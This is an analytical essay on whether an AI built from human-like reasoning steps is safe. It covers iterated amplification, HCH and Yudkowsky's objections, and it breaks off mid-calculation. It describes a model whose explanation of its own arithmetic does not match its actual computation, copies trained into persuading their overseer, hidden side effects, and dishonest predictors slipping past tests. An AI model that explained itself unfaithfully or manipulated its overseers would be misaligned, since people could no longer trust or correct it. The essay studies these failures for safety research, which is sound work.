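# Is an AI system safe if every step of its reasoning is human-like?

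## The argument from human-like parts

Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence rest on the idea that people can trust a whole system, even one that does things no single person could do, if its reasoning consists only of steps that a person would take and another person could check. The main objection is that ordinary steps can together form a dangerous plan.

The idea appeals to people because of how developers make current systems. A language model is a program that produces text one word at a time. Developers don't write the rules it uses to pick words. They train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the strategies a model learns in training as opaque even to its developers in *Tracing the thoughts of a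 large language model* (2025). Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer looks only at the final answer, the score doesn't directly depend on how the model reached it.

Developers hope to achieve alignment, which means that a system tries to do what the people it works for want. Some people set a higher bar. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said that an aligned system would do what its users want even when they make a mistake. For example, it would refuse if a user asked it to shoot them in the foot.

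An overseer, the person or system that judges a model's steps or results, has to decide whether a system behaves this way. This gets harder as the work grows beyond what the overseer can check. Few people could read a million lines of computer code and vouch for them. Decomposition is one way around this difficulty. It splits a task into parts small enough for the overseer to judge, then combines the answers. This relies on judgements about the parts to support a judgement about the whole.

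### The three premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every step the system takes is human-like.
2. Human-like steps are safe.
3. If the steps are safe, the system they make up is safe.

To show that every step is human-like, a developer needs evidence about the steps the system really takes. A transcript is not enough unless someone has shown that it matches the computation. The evidence also has to cover the steps that connect the others, such as choosing which question goes to which worker. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that human engineering offers a precedent. He said that many people at many firms helped make his computer, that each could have explained their part to someone else, and that "no step along this chain is superhuman". This is good support for the claim that human-sized steps can produce something beyond any single person, but only inspecting a particular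 AI system can settle whether it works in such steps.

The obvious evidence that human-like steps are safe is the record of people taking them. Conjecture appeals to that record in the post that introduced its own safety proposal. The company wants systems that are as safe as humans and for the same reasons, though it adds in a footnote that it does not consider humans inherently aligned. It argues that human-like systems would be more familiar, since people have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well and their laws assume roughly human abilities. One commenter on the post thought even this was too generous, because nobody seems to know how to build a company whose leaders behave well, AI safety organisations included. The record also comes from people who sleep and work at human speed, and those conditions do not hold for a machine that takes the same steps thousands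 of times faster.

Calling a step safe is also ambiguous. It could mean that the step does no harm on its own, which is nearly always true of a small enough step, such as a single inference or line of code. Or it could mean that such steps do no harm however someone combines them, which is false, since people planned every fraud and war on record using reasoning that other people could follow. A defender of the argument therefore has to use the first meaning, and the argument then depends mostly on the claim that safety carries over from the steps to the whole.

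The claim that a system is safe because each step of its reasoning is human-like needs either a reason to think that safety carries over from the steps to the whole system, or tests of the whole system. Anyone who had good tests of the whole system would hardly need the argument, because its appeal was that people could judge the steps when the system was too large for them to judge as a whole.

### What "human-like" can mean

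People call a step human-like when its output resembles a person's, when the process behind it does, or when a person can follow it. Even in simple arithmetic, a step can meet one of these criteria but not another.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, by now an old model, adds 36 and 59. It answers 95, as a person would, but doesn't use the method children learn at school. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit exactly. The model then combines the two to get 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the textbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation is easy to follow, but it describes a different calculation from the one the researchers traced.

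The researchers suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide. They acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts of its own. One sum in one model doesn't show how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a step can have a human output and a readable explanation without a human process behind it. Leahy had made a similar complaint about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If someone asked it why it did something, deleted the reply and asked again, it might give a completely different story.

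A human process can also be one that nobody can follow. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, told Leahy that scientists often pursue hunches they cannot explain. Hunches are human, but even the scientist who has one cannot follow the thinking behind it. Other people have nothing to check until the scientist runs an experiment and shows them the result.

The distinction matters because the premises use "human-like" in different senses. The human track record is evidence about human processes, so Conjecture asks for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A grandmaster's record is not evidence about a program that finds the same moves by some other route. An overseer, meanwhile, needs to be able to follow the steps, and the steps shown must be the ones the system took. Resemblance in output is the easiest of these to measure and the most direct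 result of training on human text, but it supports the argument least. For the argument to have a chance, then, a human-like step must be the kind that a person would take and that another person could follow and check.

### What passes from the steps to the whole

The fallacy of composition is the unsupported inference that a whole has a property because every part has it. Inferring from parts to whole is sometimes sound. A chair whose parts are all wooden is wooden, but a chair whose parts are all cheap may be expensive if a famous designer made it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division* (1999), use two distinctions to explain when the inference is sound. The first is whether the property is absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to others of its sort. Being green is absolute, but being light is relative,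 since a light tractor weighs far more than a heavy suitcase. The second is whether the property depends on how the parts fit together. Green peas are green on a plate or in a tin, but edible ingredients make an edible meal only if the cook combines them properly.

On their analysis, a property passes reliably from parts to whole only if it is absolute and does not depend on how the parts are arranged. Safety seems to meet neither condition. People hold a kitchen knife and a nuclear reactor to different standards of safety, and how dangerous a thing is depends heavily on what it is connected to.

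Some properties of the steps in a chain of reasoning pass to the whole system by definition. For example, if no step uses the network, the system does not use the network, because "the system uses the network" just means that some step does. The only thing to check is that every step has been included.

The result of a calculation, by contrast, is correct if every step is correct. In practice, though, each step people take is only probably correct, and small chances of error add up over a long chain. A shopkeeper who rarely makes a mistake adding up five prices will almost certainly make one adding up a year of receipts by hand. But the chance of a correct total falls only gradually as the chain grows, and the shopkeeper can raise it by adding the columns a second time.

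A process can cause harm even when each step is harmless and carried out correctly. In an office, for example, one clerk might enter new suppliers from a form, another match invoices to orders, a third release any payment below a set limit and a fourth file the receipts. Suppose a manager has invented one of the suppliers and written the orders. All the clerks follow their rules, and an auditor who watches any one of them sees routine work, but every month the company pays a firm that does not exist. More careful clerks would not prevent this. Somebody has to compare the form, the order and the bank account and ask who the supplier is.

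The harm doesn't require a crooked manager either. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still compromise safety, because the jobs serve some other goal. Their main example is NASA's space shuttle. The shuttle had over 4,000 critical components, and NASA was operating with over 3,000 waivers, each a permission to fly despite a potential problem that nobody had fully resolved. Any one waiver may well have been reasonable. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA had also given shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline.

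Leveson, an engineer at MIT, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen even though no component has failed. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises when components interact within a larger setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this view to AI and treats the organisation around a model, including its policies and culture, as part of the system whose safety is in question. If that is right, even a complete inspection of a model's reasoning would leave out parts of that system.

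A small formal example isolates the mechanism. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes an AI agent, a program that acts towards a goal, as a set of capabilities, together with rules by which some capabilities unlock others. To find everything an agent can reach, start with its set, apply every rule whose conditions the set meets, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. Write cl(A) for the outcome when the starting set is A. Now suppose that there is a single rule, by which u and v together unlock a forbidden capability f. Then:

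- cl({u}) = {u}
- cl({v}) = {v}
- cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

An inspector who examines an agent that has only u, or one that has only v, finds nothing wrong. But if the two agents pool what they have, they reach f, much as two employees could get into a strongroom together if one had the key and the other had the alarm code. This happens only because the rule requires both u and v. If u alone led to f, the agent with u would have failed its inspection, and checking each agent separately would have been enough.

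Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is old. Computer security specialists have known for decades that attackers combine permissions that look harmless individually. His paper is a preprint from a company that holds a provisional patent on the method, so its larger claims warrant some caution, but anyone can check the example by hand. He also found joint requirements in 42.6% of a sample of task records from public benchmarks in which AI systems use several tools. That figure includes harmless joint requirements, so it doesn't estimate how often combinations become dangerous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely in a group, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, has made the corresponding point about alignment.

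These results show that "the system is safe" does not follow from "every step is safe" without a further premise about how the steps fit together. They don't show how often a system built from safe steps is dangerous. Such a premise may well be available, since the way parts are arranged can also make the whole safer than the parts. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt. Air traffic control, as Dulac and colleagues describe it, owes its safety to designers who divided the airspace into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for careful controllers to correct mistakes in time.

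People rely on the argument, attack it or test it in eight cases: iterated amplification, Yudkowsky's reply to it, experiments in splitting a problem among many workers, AI debate, cognitive emulation, a thought experiment about deception, training by approval of each step, and the readable reasoning of deployed models. The questions for each case are what anyone has verified about the parts, what they infer from this about the whole, and whether the inference holds.

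## Iterated amplification: a strong reasoner built from copies of a weak one

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began publishing the ideas behind iterated amplification in 2016 and developed them further at OpenAI. He wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks that no person can do or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human planners, but it would copy their mistakes too. Learning from how real transit systems turn out would mean waiting about ten years for each result. Rewarding something easier to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, might teach the model to manipulate users.

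Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), describes the trade-off that motivates it. Methods that keep a model close to human behaviour make it less likely to pursue something its users don't want, but also limit it to roughly human ability. A model that discovers its own strategies can exceed human ability, but it needs a goal, and nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Christiano proposed keeping each model close to human behaviour and getting the extra ability from many copies working together.

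### One round of the scheme

Each round trains a new model with the help of the previous one:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is a person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is a team of H, many copies of A[n] and any tools they use, such as written notes. H receives a question, thinks of smaller questions that would help, sends each one to a copy, and uses the replies to answer the original question. Distill trains a single model, A[n+1], to give the answers the team would have given. H begins the next round with copies of A[n+1].

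Cotra imagines H building a personal assistant this way. H first trains A[0] to do what a human assistant does, such as writing emails and arranging meetings. A[0] is no better at this than H, but it is fast and H can copy it. One copy can look for a meeting time while another balances the client's budget, and H can combine the results. Cotra assumes that A[0] has nearly human abilities. A commenter on her post called this assumption misleading. In the 2018 paper, the first model answers at random, and H starts by answering the easy questions alone.

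The team that each model imitates grows quickly. Suppose H uses two copies in every round and A[0] is useless. Then A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates a person with two such helpers, or three people in total, and A[3] imitates seven. Another commenter worked out that A[n] imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is over a million after 20 rounds. Nobody could run a team of that size for every question. Distillation makes this unnecessary, because each round ends with one model that answers directly.

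The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go in a similar way. A neural network suggested moves, a search procedure used those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. But Go has a winner, so the results showed whether the program was improving. Christiano's scheme has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines the replies.

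### HCH and a small tree of questions

The scheme approximates an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end, forming an infinite tree with a person at every branching point. If distillation lost nothing, repeated rounds would bring the model's answers closer to those of the tree. Nobody could build HCH. Christiano thought in 2016 that it was the best precise definition available of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, though he said it had plenty of problems.

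Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) works through an example in which the model cannot answer by itself whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The tree below adds a lower level to his example, for a copy that doesn't know salt's solubility.

- Which is more soluble in water, table salt or table sugar? *Sugar, by about six times.*
  - How do people measure solubility? *By how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.*
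  - How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? *360 grams.*
    - How much dissolves in 100 millilitres? *36 grams.*
    - How many times does 100 millilitres go into a litre? *Ten.*
  - How much table sugar dissolves in a litre of water? *2 kilograms.*

Every step here is human-like. After distillation, the new model can answer the top-level question directly, and H can use it for a single step of a harder task, such as planning a recipe.

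The person at the top never sees the two lowest questions and has to trust the figure of 360 grams, which matters little when the subject is salt. Christiano also considered a much harder case, in which people who have never learned calculus write a good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. None of them could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many workers who could still write correct sentences about it. He wrote that this sounded like a hard problem. It resembles a case Yudkowsky later raised against him, in which a system understands things that none of its workers do.

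Part of Christiano's answer is to let the workers share more. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. In weak HCH, workers only pass questions down the tree and answers up. In strong HCH, they can also write to one another and use a shared memory, so knowledge can keep building up after any one worker's day ends. The group could then carry out any computation a computer can, but the workers could also run a dangerous program without understanding it.

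Zhu argues that such a group could get very far. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes the proof take 100 times as long. Then a person with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. A large enough tree could supply that much thinking. But the argument assumes that more time always makes up for less ability, which is most of what a sceptic would deny.

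### The safety argument

Christiano's case for safety works like a proof by induction, which shows that something holds at the first stage and that if it holds at one stage, it also holds at the next. Harmful optimisation here means searching for ways to achieve something the operators don't want, such as hiding mistakes from them.

1. A[0] does no harmful optimisation.
2. If A[n] does none, then the team Amplify(H, A[n]) does none.
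3. If the team does none, then the model A[n+1] that learns from it does none.

If all three hold in every round, no model in the series does any harmful optimisation, however capable it becomes.

Christiano holds that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures inside a system, and he wants to combine harmless agents in a way that adds ability without adding such pressures. He does not claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. His argument relies on the further premise that the parts can be combined in this way. The simple argument from human-like steps has no such premise, though Christiano still has to show that his is true.

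Amplification can break the induction even when every agent means well. Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests increasing the number of views, which is a sensible subgoal. Another group receives only that subgoal and achieves it by counting every view three times. Neither group intends fraud, but the second doesn't know that the views are meant to increase revenue.

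Distillation can break the induction because a model can match the team's answers without working the way the team does. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that training discards the splitting of questions, and that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way. They count this as an advantage, since working through small pieces is often inefficient. The drawback for safety is that only the team takes human-like steps. The new model's output is human-like at best, and the model could give the right answers throughout training but behave differently on a new kind of question.

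Christiano's main protection is to keep the overseer more capable than the model. A[n+1] should be more capable than A[n] but less capable than a team of many copies of A[n], so the team can check A[n+1]'s work. Zhu describes random audits in which the team examines a model's reasoning thoroughly and penalises the model heavily for anything subversive. Thorough audits take a lot of work, but the team can run them rarely if the penalty is high enough to deter subversion.

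The induction also has to hold despite copying errors. If each model learned a slightly distorted version of what H values, the distortion could be severe after a hundred rounds. Christiano therefore wants each round to pass on corrigibility, by which he means that a system tries to help its operators, keeps them in control and asks when it is unsure what they would approve of. He thinks that corrigibility is simpler to learn than human values and that a fairly corrigible system would want to become more corrigible, which would correct errors. This is an intuition rather than a result. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility proved hard to learn or easy to lose.

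### Reliability, security and informed oversight

Combining many copies makes mistakes more likely unless something corrects them. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing badly, H consults ten copies, and a single failure ruins the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a model learns to imitate that team and H consults ten copies of the new model, the failure rate rises to about 63%.

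Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies so that they fail less often than one copy does. In his simplest version, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If the copies fail independently and those that haven't failed can recognise a good proposal, the vote goes wrong only when at least two copies fail. If each copy fails with probability ε, at least two fail with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1% that is about 0.03%, so the chance that at least one of ten such groups fails is about 0.3%.

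Both conditions are hard to meet. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake on a question, and voting can't correct it. Even sound copies may disagree. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random and nobody can tell which answers are good. Voting can't bring the error rate below 1% in this case. He also warns that a bad copy much cleverer than the others could sway the outcome. He wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the project of building a strong aligned agent from weak ones.

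A system that rarely fails on ordinary questions may still fail every time on an unusual one. Security amplification aims to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano imagines an agent that goes wrong whenever it reads a certain phrase. He suggests that no copy should read the whole message. One copy might look at a single word, while another receives only a description of how several words fit together and can ask about them. An attacker would then have to make the copies produce the phrase among themselves. The same method might guard against a persuasive but wrong argument if the copies examined each inference separately. Christiano later noted that dividing the work this way could not be enough by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

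Informed oversight addresses the distillation step. An overseer who sees only a model's action may miss a harmful side effect that the model knows about. Christiano wants the model to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for, and suggests that the program producing the explanations could share some of the model's internals. Zhu compares this to a tax audit, where a company that lies about its spending has trouble making the figures add up. He admits that a model's explanations aren't guaranteed to match its reasoning, but thinks honesty is probably the easiest way for the model to score well. The comparison is weaker for a model that explains itself wrongly without lying. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it explained its addition, and an auditor would have found nothing wrong with its answer or the method it described.

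### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the training loop works at all. They chose five small problems where a computer can check every answer, and compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on questions paired with correct answers.

The researchers wrote a short program to act as H in place of a person. It split each question by a fixed rule. A second model learned to imitate it, so the researchers needed to run the program only a limited number of times.

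| Task | How the program splits it | Times the program was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after many identical shuffles | Find where it is after half of them, then apply the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Work out one variable in a list of linked definitions | Work out the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over every input that fits a pattern | Set the first free digit to 0, then to 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
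| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask about that one | 20,000 |

In the shuffling task, a model that can handle four shuffles in a row can help answer a question about eight. The program queries the model for the item's position after four shuffles, then for where an item in that position goes after four more. The new model learns to answer the question about eight in a single step, and the next round can reach sixteen.

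Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown in training, although it used about twice as much computation for each question. It needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. The experiment achieved its aim, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as matching supervised learning with less information.

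The detailed results also show that both steps introduced errors. The trained model was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on deeper questions than its members were on the questions one level down. These losses were small enough for training to succeed, but detecting them across a series of models would require another method if there were no correct answers to test against.

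The researchers acknowledged the limits of toy tasks. They supplied splitting rules that they knew to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can find good ways to split a messy problem. Ought, a non-profit, set out to study that question with human workers. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than safety. A model that computes distances in a small network has little opportunity for harmful optimisation, so its success is evidence that amplification can add ability but little evidence that it adds nothing harmful.

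Christiano and colleagues had other reasons to expect the method to extend to real problems. To compare two transit designs, H could ask separate copies about cost, usefulness and possible risks, and each copy could split its question further. This division needn't be efficient, because the next model has something to learn from if ten copies do even 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or office politics to manage. Human organisations do have such handicaps and still outperform individuals at many things. That is a fair argument for capability, but the false invoices also came from human organisations.

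### Armstrong's criticisms

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, wrote a critique based mainly on Cotra's summary. He criticized the claim that amplification preserves alignment, but had no real objection to distillation.

He argued that an agent is usually aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, may be harmless only because it can't control which messages people send or receive. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] does and P[n] the strategies available to it. Someone might well show that A[n+1] is safe on T[n] with P[n]. But the scheme is meant to build a more capable system, so A[n+1] has to be safe on T[n+1] with P[n+1], and A[n]'s safety on earlier tasks doesn't establish that.

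Armstrong thinks splitting up a task makes this worse, because a worker often can't tell whether an action is acceptable without knowing the wider context. A driver taking someone to an important meeting might reasonably run over a common pigeon, but not a bird that was the last male of its species. H could give every worker the full context, but then there would be little point in dividing the work.

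He also worried about H, who heads a very capable team of copies and depends on them to summarise information and predict what each plan will do. Their choice of what to include could lead H to almost any decision, even if every sentence were true. A bias shared by all the copies would be enough to cause this, even without a conspiracy.

Ordinary working habits could even train the copies to manipulate H. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan, accepts the first one that looks good and stops the other copies. The next model learns from the plans H accepted. After a few rounds, Armstrong argued, the models would become very good at producing plans that H accepts, whether or not the plans are good. H might try to screen out corrupt models, but that would favour models that look honest.

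Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, replied that Cotra's summary had left out corrigibility. In Christiano's account, the copies try to help the user and keep the user in control, and small errors in learning to do this might matter less than small errors in learning human values. Dai added that this advantage could be illusory. Christiano accepted that people might have many concerns about his use of corrigibility, but he didn't see why inconsistent human values, one of Armstrong's main worries, were a problem for it. A commenter who worked with Ought agreed that human involvement does not guarantee alignment. He thought the scheme's advantage was dividing work into tasks people can understand, so that investigators could trace a failure to particular questions.

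Corrigibility helps most with Armstrong's point about context, because a worker who is unsure about the pigeon can ask. It helps less with the selection of persuasive plans, because choosing the first plan that H likes is itself a form of optimisation, and it favours persuasive plans whatever the copies intend. For the induction to hold, H would have to avoid choosing plans this way or find a way to detect the effects, which is the aim of informed oversight.

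### What the model knows and the tree cannot find out

In 2016 Christiano called capability amplification "the most plausible route to defining the goals of powerful AI systems". He also looked for limits to what a team could find out. Suppose a person's brain contains an arbitrary rule that answers yes or no to any string of digits, and the person can take in only one digit per second. A team that has N seconds cannot learn the rule's answer for a string of more than N digits, however it organises itself. He thought a similar limit might apply to knowledge of human values, but that a system with a basic grasp of what people want could stay under their control and learn the rest later.

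Knowledge the model has but the team cannot reach is harder to deal with. Translation is the standard example. A model trained on a huge amount of text can learn which phrase sounds right from patterns too numerous for anyone to list. A team that splits a sentence into words and grammatical rules may translate it worse and be unable to tell why the model chose a different translation. The team then cannot check whether the model used its knowledge honestly. In one exchange about translation, Christiano conceded that this obstacle could well be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

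His case for the scheme became more modest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he argued that even if iterated amplification isn't the answer to AI safety, it probably shares subproblems with whatever will matter later. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, where he and his colleagues worked on the gap between what a model knows and what its overseers can find out. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined a model that guards a diamond in a vault and knows that a thief has tampered with the camera, while the overseers still see a diamond on the screen. Splitting the question among a thousand people wouldn't help if they all had to rely on the same picture.

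More recent work still uses weak supervisors to train a stronger model, but not always with a tree of questions. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained weak models on data at a human level of difficulty, then combined their predictions for each word-piece to supervise a stronger model. The stronger model improved both on test questions like those in its training and on other kinds. This resembles the part of Christiano's scheme in which a group teaches a single model, but no person splits the question or combines the answers. The improvement is evidence that weak supervisors can make a stronger model's work better, but it doesn't show whether they would notice if that model were hiding something from them.

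## Yudkowsky's objection: good workers in a system none of them understands

Christiano's argument works only if combining harmless agents adds ability without adding harmful aims. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't understand how this was supposed to work. MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded, published the essay with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

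Yudkowsky didn't claim to describe Christiano's views as Christiano would. His general complaint was that the scheme had many adjustable parts, and that solving one problem tended to make another worse. For example, if each worker thinks for only a day, developers can collect enough examples of their work, but it is hard to see how the workers could understand anything difficult. The two men agreed that a system of aligned parts isn't always aligned and that the scheme needs a further assumption, but Yudkowsky couldn't tell what that assumption was.

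### The Chinese Room in reverse

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English and sits in a room, following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that people outside receive sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, so the room doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though nothing inside it does.

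If he is right, no part of the room understands Chinese, but the whole room does. The parts' lack of understanding doesn't carry over to the whole, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect good intentions to carry over any more reliably. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

His counterexample is a group of good people who operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing one symbol at a time. If the computation is a plan to hurt someone, their goodness has no effect on it. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which symbol to change.

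This is worse than the case of the clerks who paid false invoices, because any of those clerks could have understood the fraud if shown the right documents. The workers in Yudkowsky's example could see every document and still not understand what they were doing.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's scheme might really look like this. He had asked what the group would be like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around other workers' phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate. Yudkowsky's underlying principle is that an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands, so the workers' good intentions don't apply to anything the group understands but no worker does.

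### A task that is hard to explain

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a group couldn't do, and Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Developers usually train a network by adjusting its numbers in the direction that reduces errors fastest. Hessian-free optimisation also takes into account how that direction changes as the numbers change, but avoids writing out the full table of those changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million numbers.

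Yudkowsky picked this task because it has no simple human metaphor. An engineer can explain a second derivative by comparing it to acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus design anything with Hessian-free optimisation. His workers know arithmetic at the start of their one day and can understand algebra by the end.

If some of the workers come to understand the invention, it is unclear how they got so far beyond what one of them can learn in a day. If none of them understands it, they resemble what Yudkowsky called an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The group might still produce the invention, but the workers couldn't tell whether someone was using it for good or evil.

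He also asked where the extra ability would come from. The Go program that inspired Christiano could learn from an outside standard, which was who won each game. Yudkowsky imagined a different program that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the program reaches after 100 steps, then continue running the program from there. This would save time, but with no outside score to learn from, the program would never get past its limit.

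Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to think. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But as he understood it, the real scheme would start with less able agents, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

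In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano and a reader discussed how much the length of each worker's life matters. The reader found it plausible that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, could match one scientist thinking for a year, because each could spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists found and the rest of the week adding to it. The reader was much more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. None of them could learn enough to contribute, so they would have to become "human transistors", carrying out tiny operations in a computation that nobody understands. Another commenter worried that even a week might be spent entirely on catching up.

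So the dilemma depends on whether a new worker has enough time to learn what the others know. If so, the group can make progress with workers who understand the whole problem. Otherwise, the knowledge has to stay spread across many people.

Christiano thought that a theory could be spread across many workers, with one holding one condition that the theory has to satisfy and a colleague holding another. He claimed that people can divide up anything they can state formally, and that intuition mostly lets a person reach the same conclusions faster. To the worry that a theory spread across workers might contain something harmful, he replied that a harmful computation has to work out how to subvert the system, so other workers could split up that reasoning and look for signs of subversion.

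This answer weakens the second half of the dilemma, because the workers wouldn't need to understand an invention fully to check it for harmful aims. But Christiano now relies on decomposition both to solve the problem and to check the solution. If some important reasoning can't be split up, the group may be unable to do the work or to check a model that can do it.

### Where misalignment comes from

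Christiano's main reply was that he aimed to combine harmless agents without introducing harmful optimisation, as his induction requires. Yudkowsky gave an example of how such optimisation could arise. A large enough group might unintentionally run a search for whatever its members approve of most strongly. He expected that a search much cleverer than the members would find ways of manipulating them, because people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the dispute was about whether thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running tests.

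A commenter objected that even ordinary people who work for others have aims of their own, so of course there is pressure towards misalignment. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have achieved it. He listed several possible sources of it. The workers might deliberately use powerful search methods to stay competitive, and be unable to keep those methods aligned. Ideas might spread through the group because something about them makes workers pass them on, whether or not they are true. A worker might sometimes start pursuing a harmful goal, either at random or in particular situations.

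The list makes Christiano's premise more useful than an assurance that the parts are good, because it gives an investigator specific things to look for. It also shows how much the investigator would have to check. Harmful ideas that spread from worker to worker are a feature of the whole group, so nobody could rule them out by interviewing the workers one at a time.

### Exact imitation

Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about Christiano's idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. A system trained to win the person's approval might not be, since it could learn to win approval by deceiving them. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano himself reasonably aligned and to let him have "the keys to the universe", expecting him to hand them back.

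Exact imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because it would avoid what he called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers ask an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can test the program on many cubes and count the steps in each solution. But a program that passes all these tests might also vary its use of the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile phone signals.

Developers can reward a property they can test for, but they want that property without side effects they would object to, and nobody can list all of those side effects. A careful team therefore has a harder problem to solve than a careless team, which can train for the property and stop there. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this general kind would add two years to a careful team's work.

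An exact copy of a person would write the same program as the person, and would hide signals in it only if the person would have. But Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could imitate a person in every respect would probably be more intelligent than any human, so developers would need a dangerously powerful system before they could build the safe one.

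Christiano had once suggested a way to get honest imitations from systems nobody trusts. Developers would train about a million varied predictors of human behaviour and compare them. Where the predictions differed, a real person would do the task, and the developers would drop predictors that had been wrong. Yudkowsky estimated what this might cost. Suppose the workers exchange a quadrillion messages and an attacker needs to corrupt only a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor can then be almost perfectly honest, so each test lowers its odds, compared with an honest one, by about one part in a million. After a million tests, the odds have fallen by a factor of:

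(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/2.7

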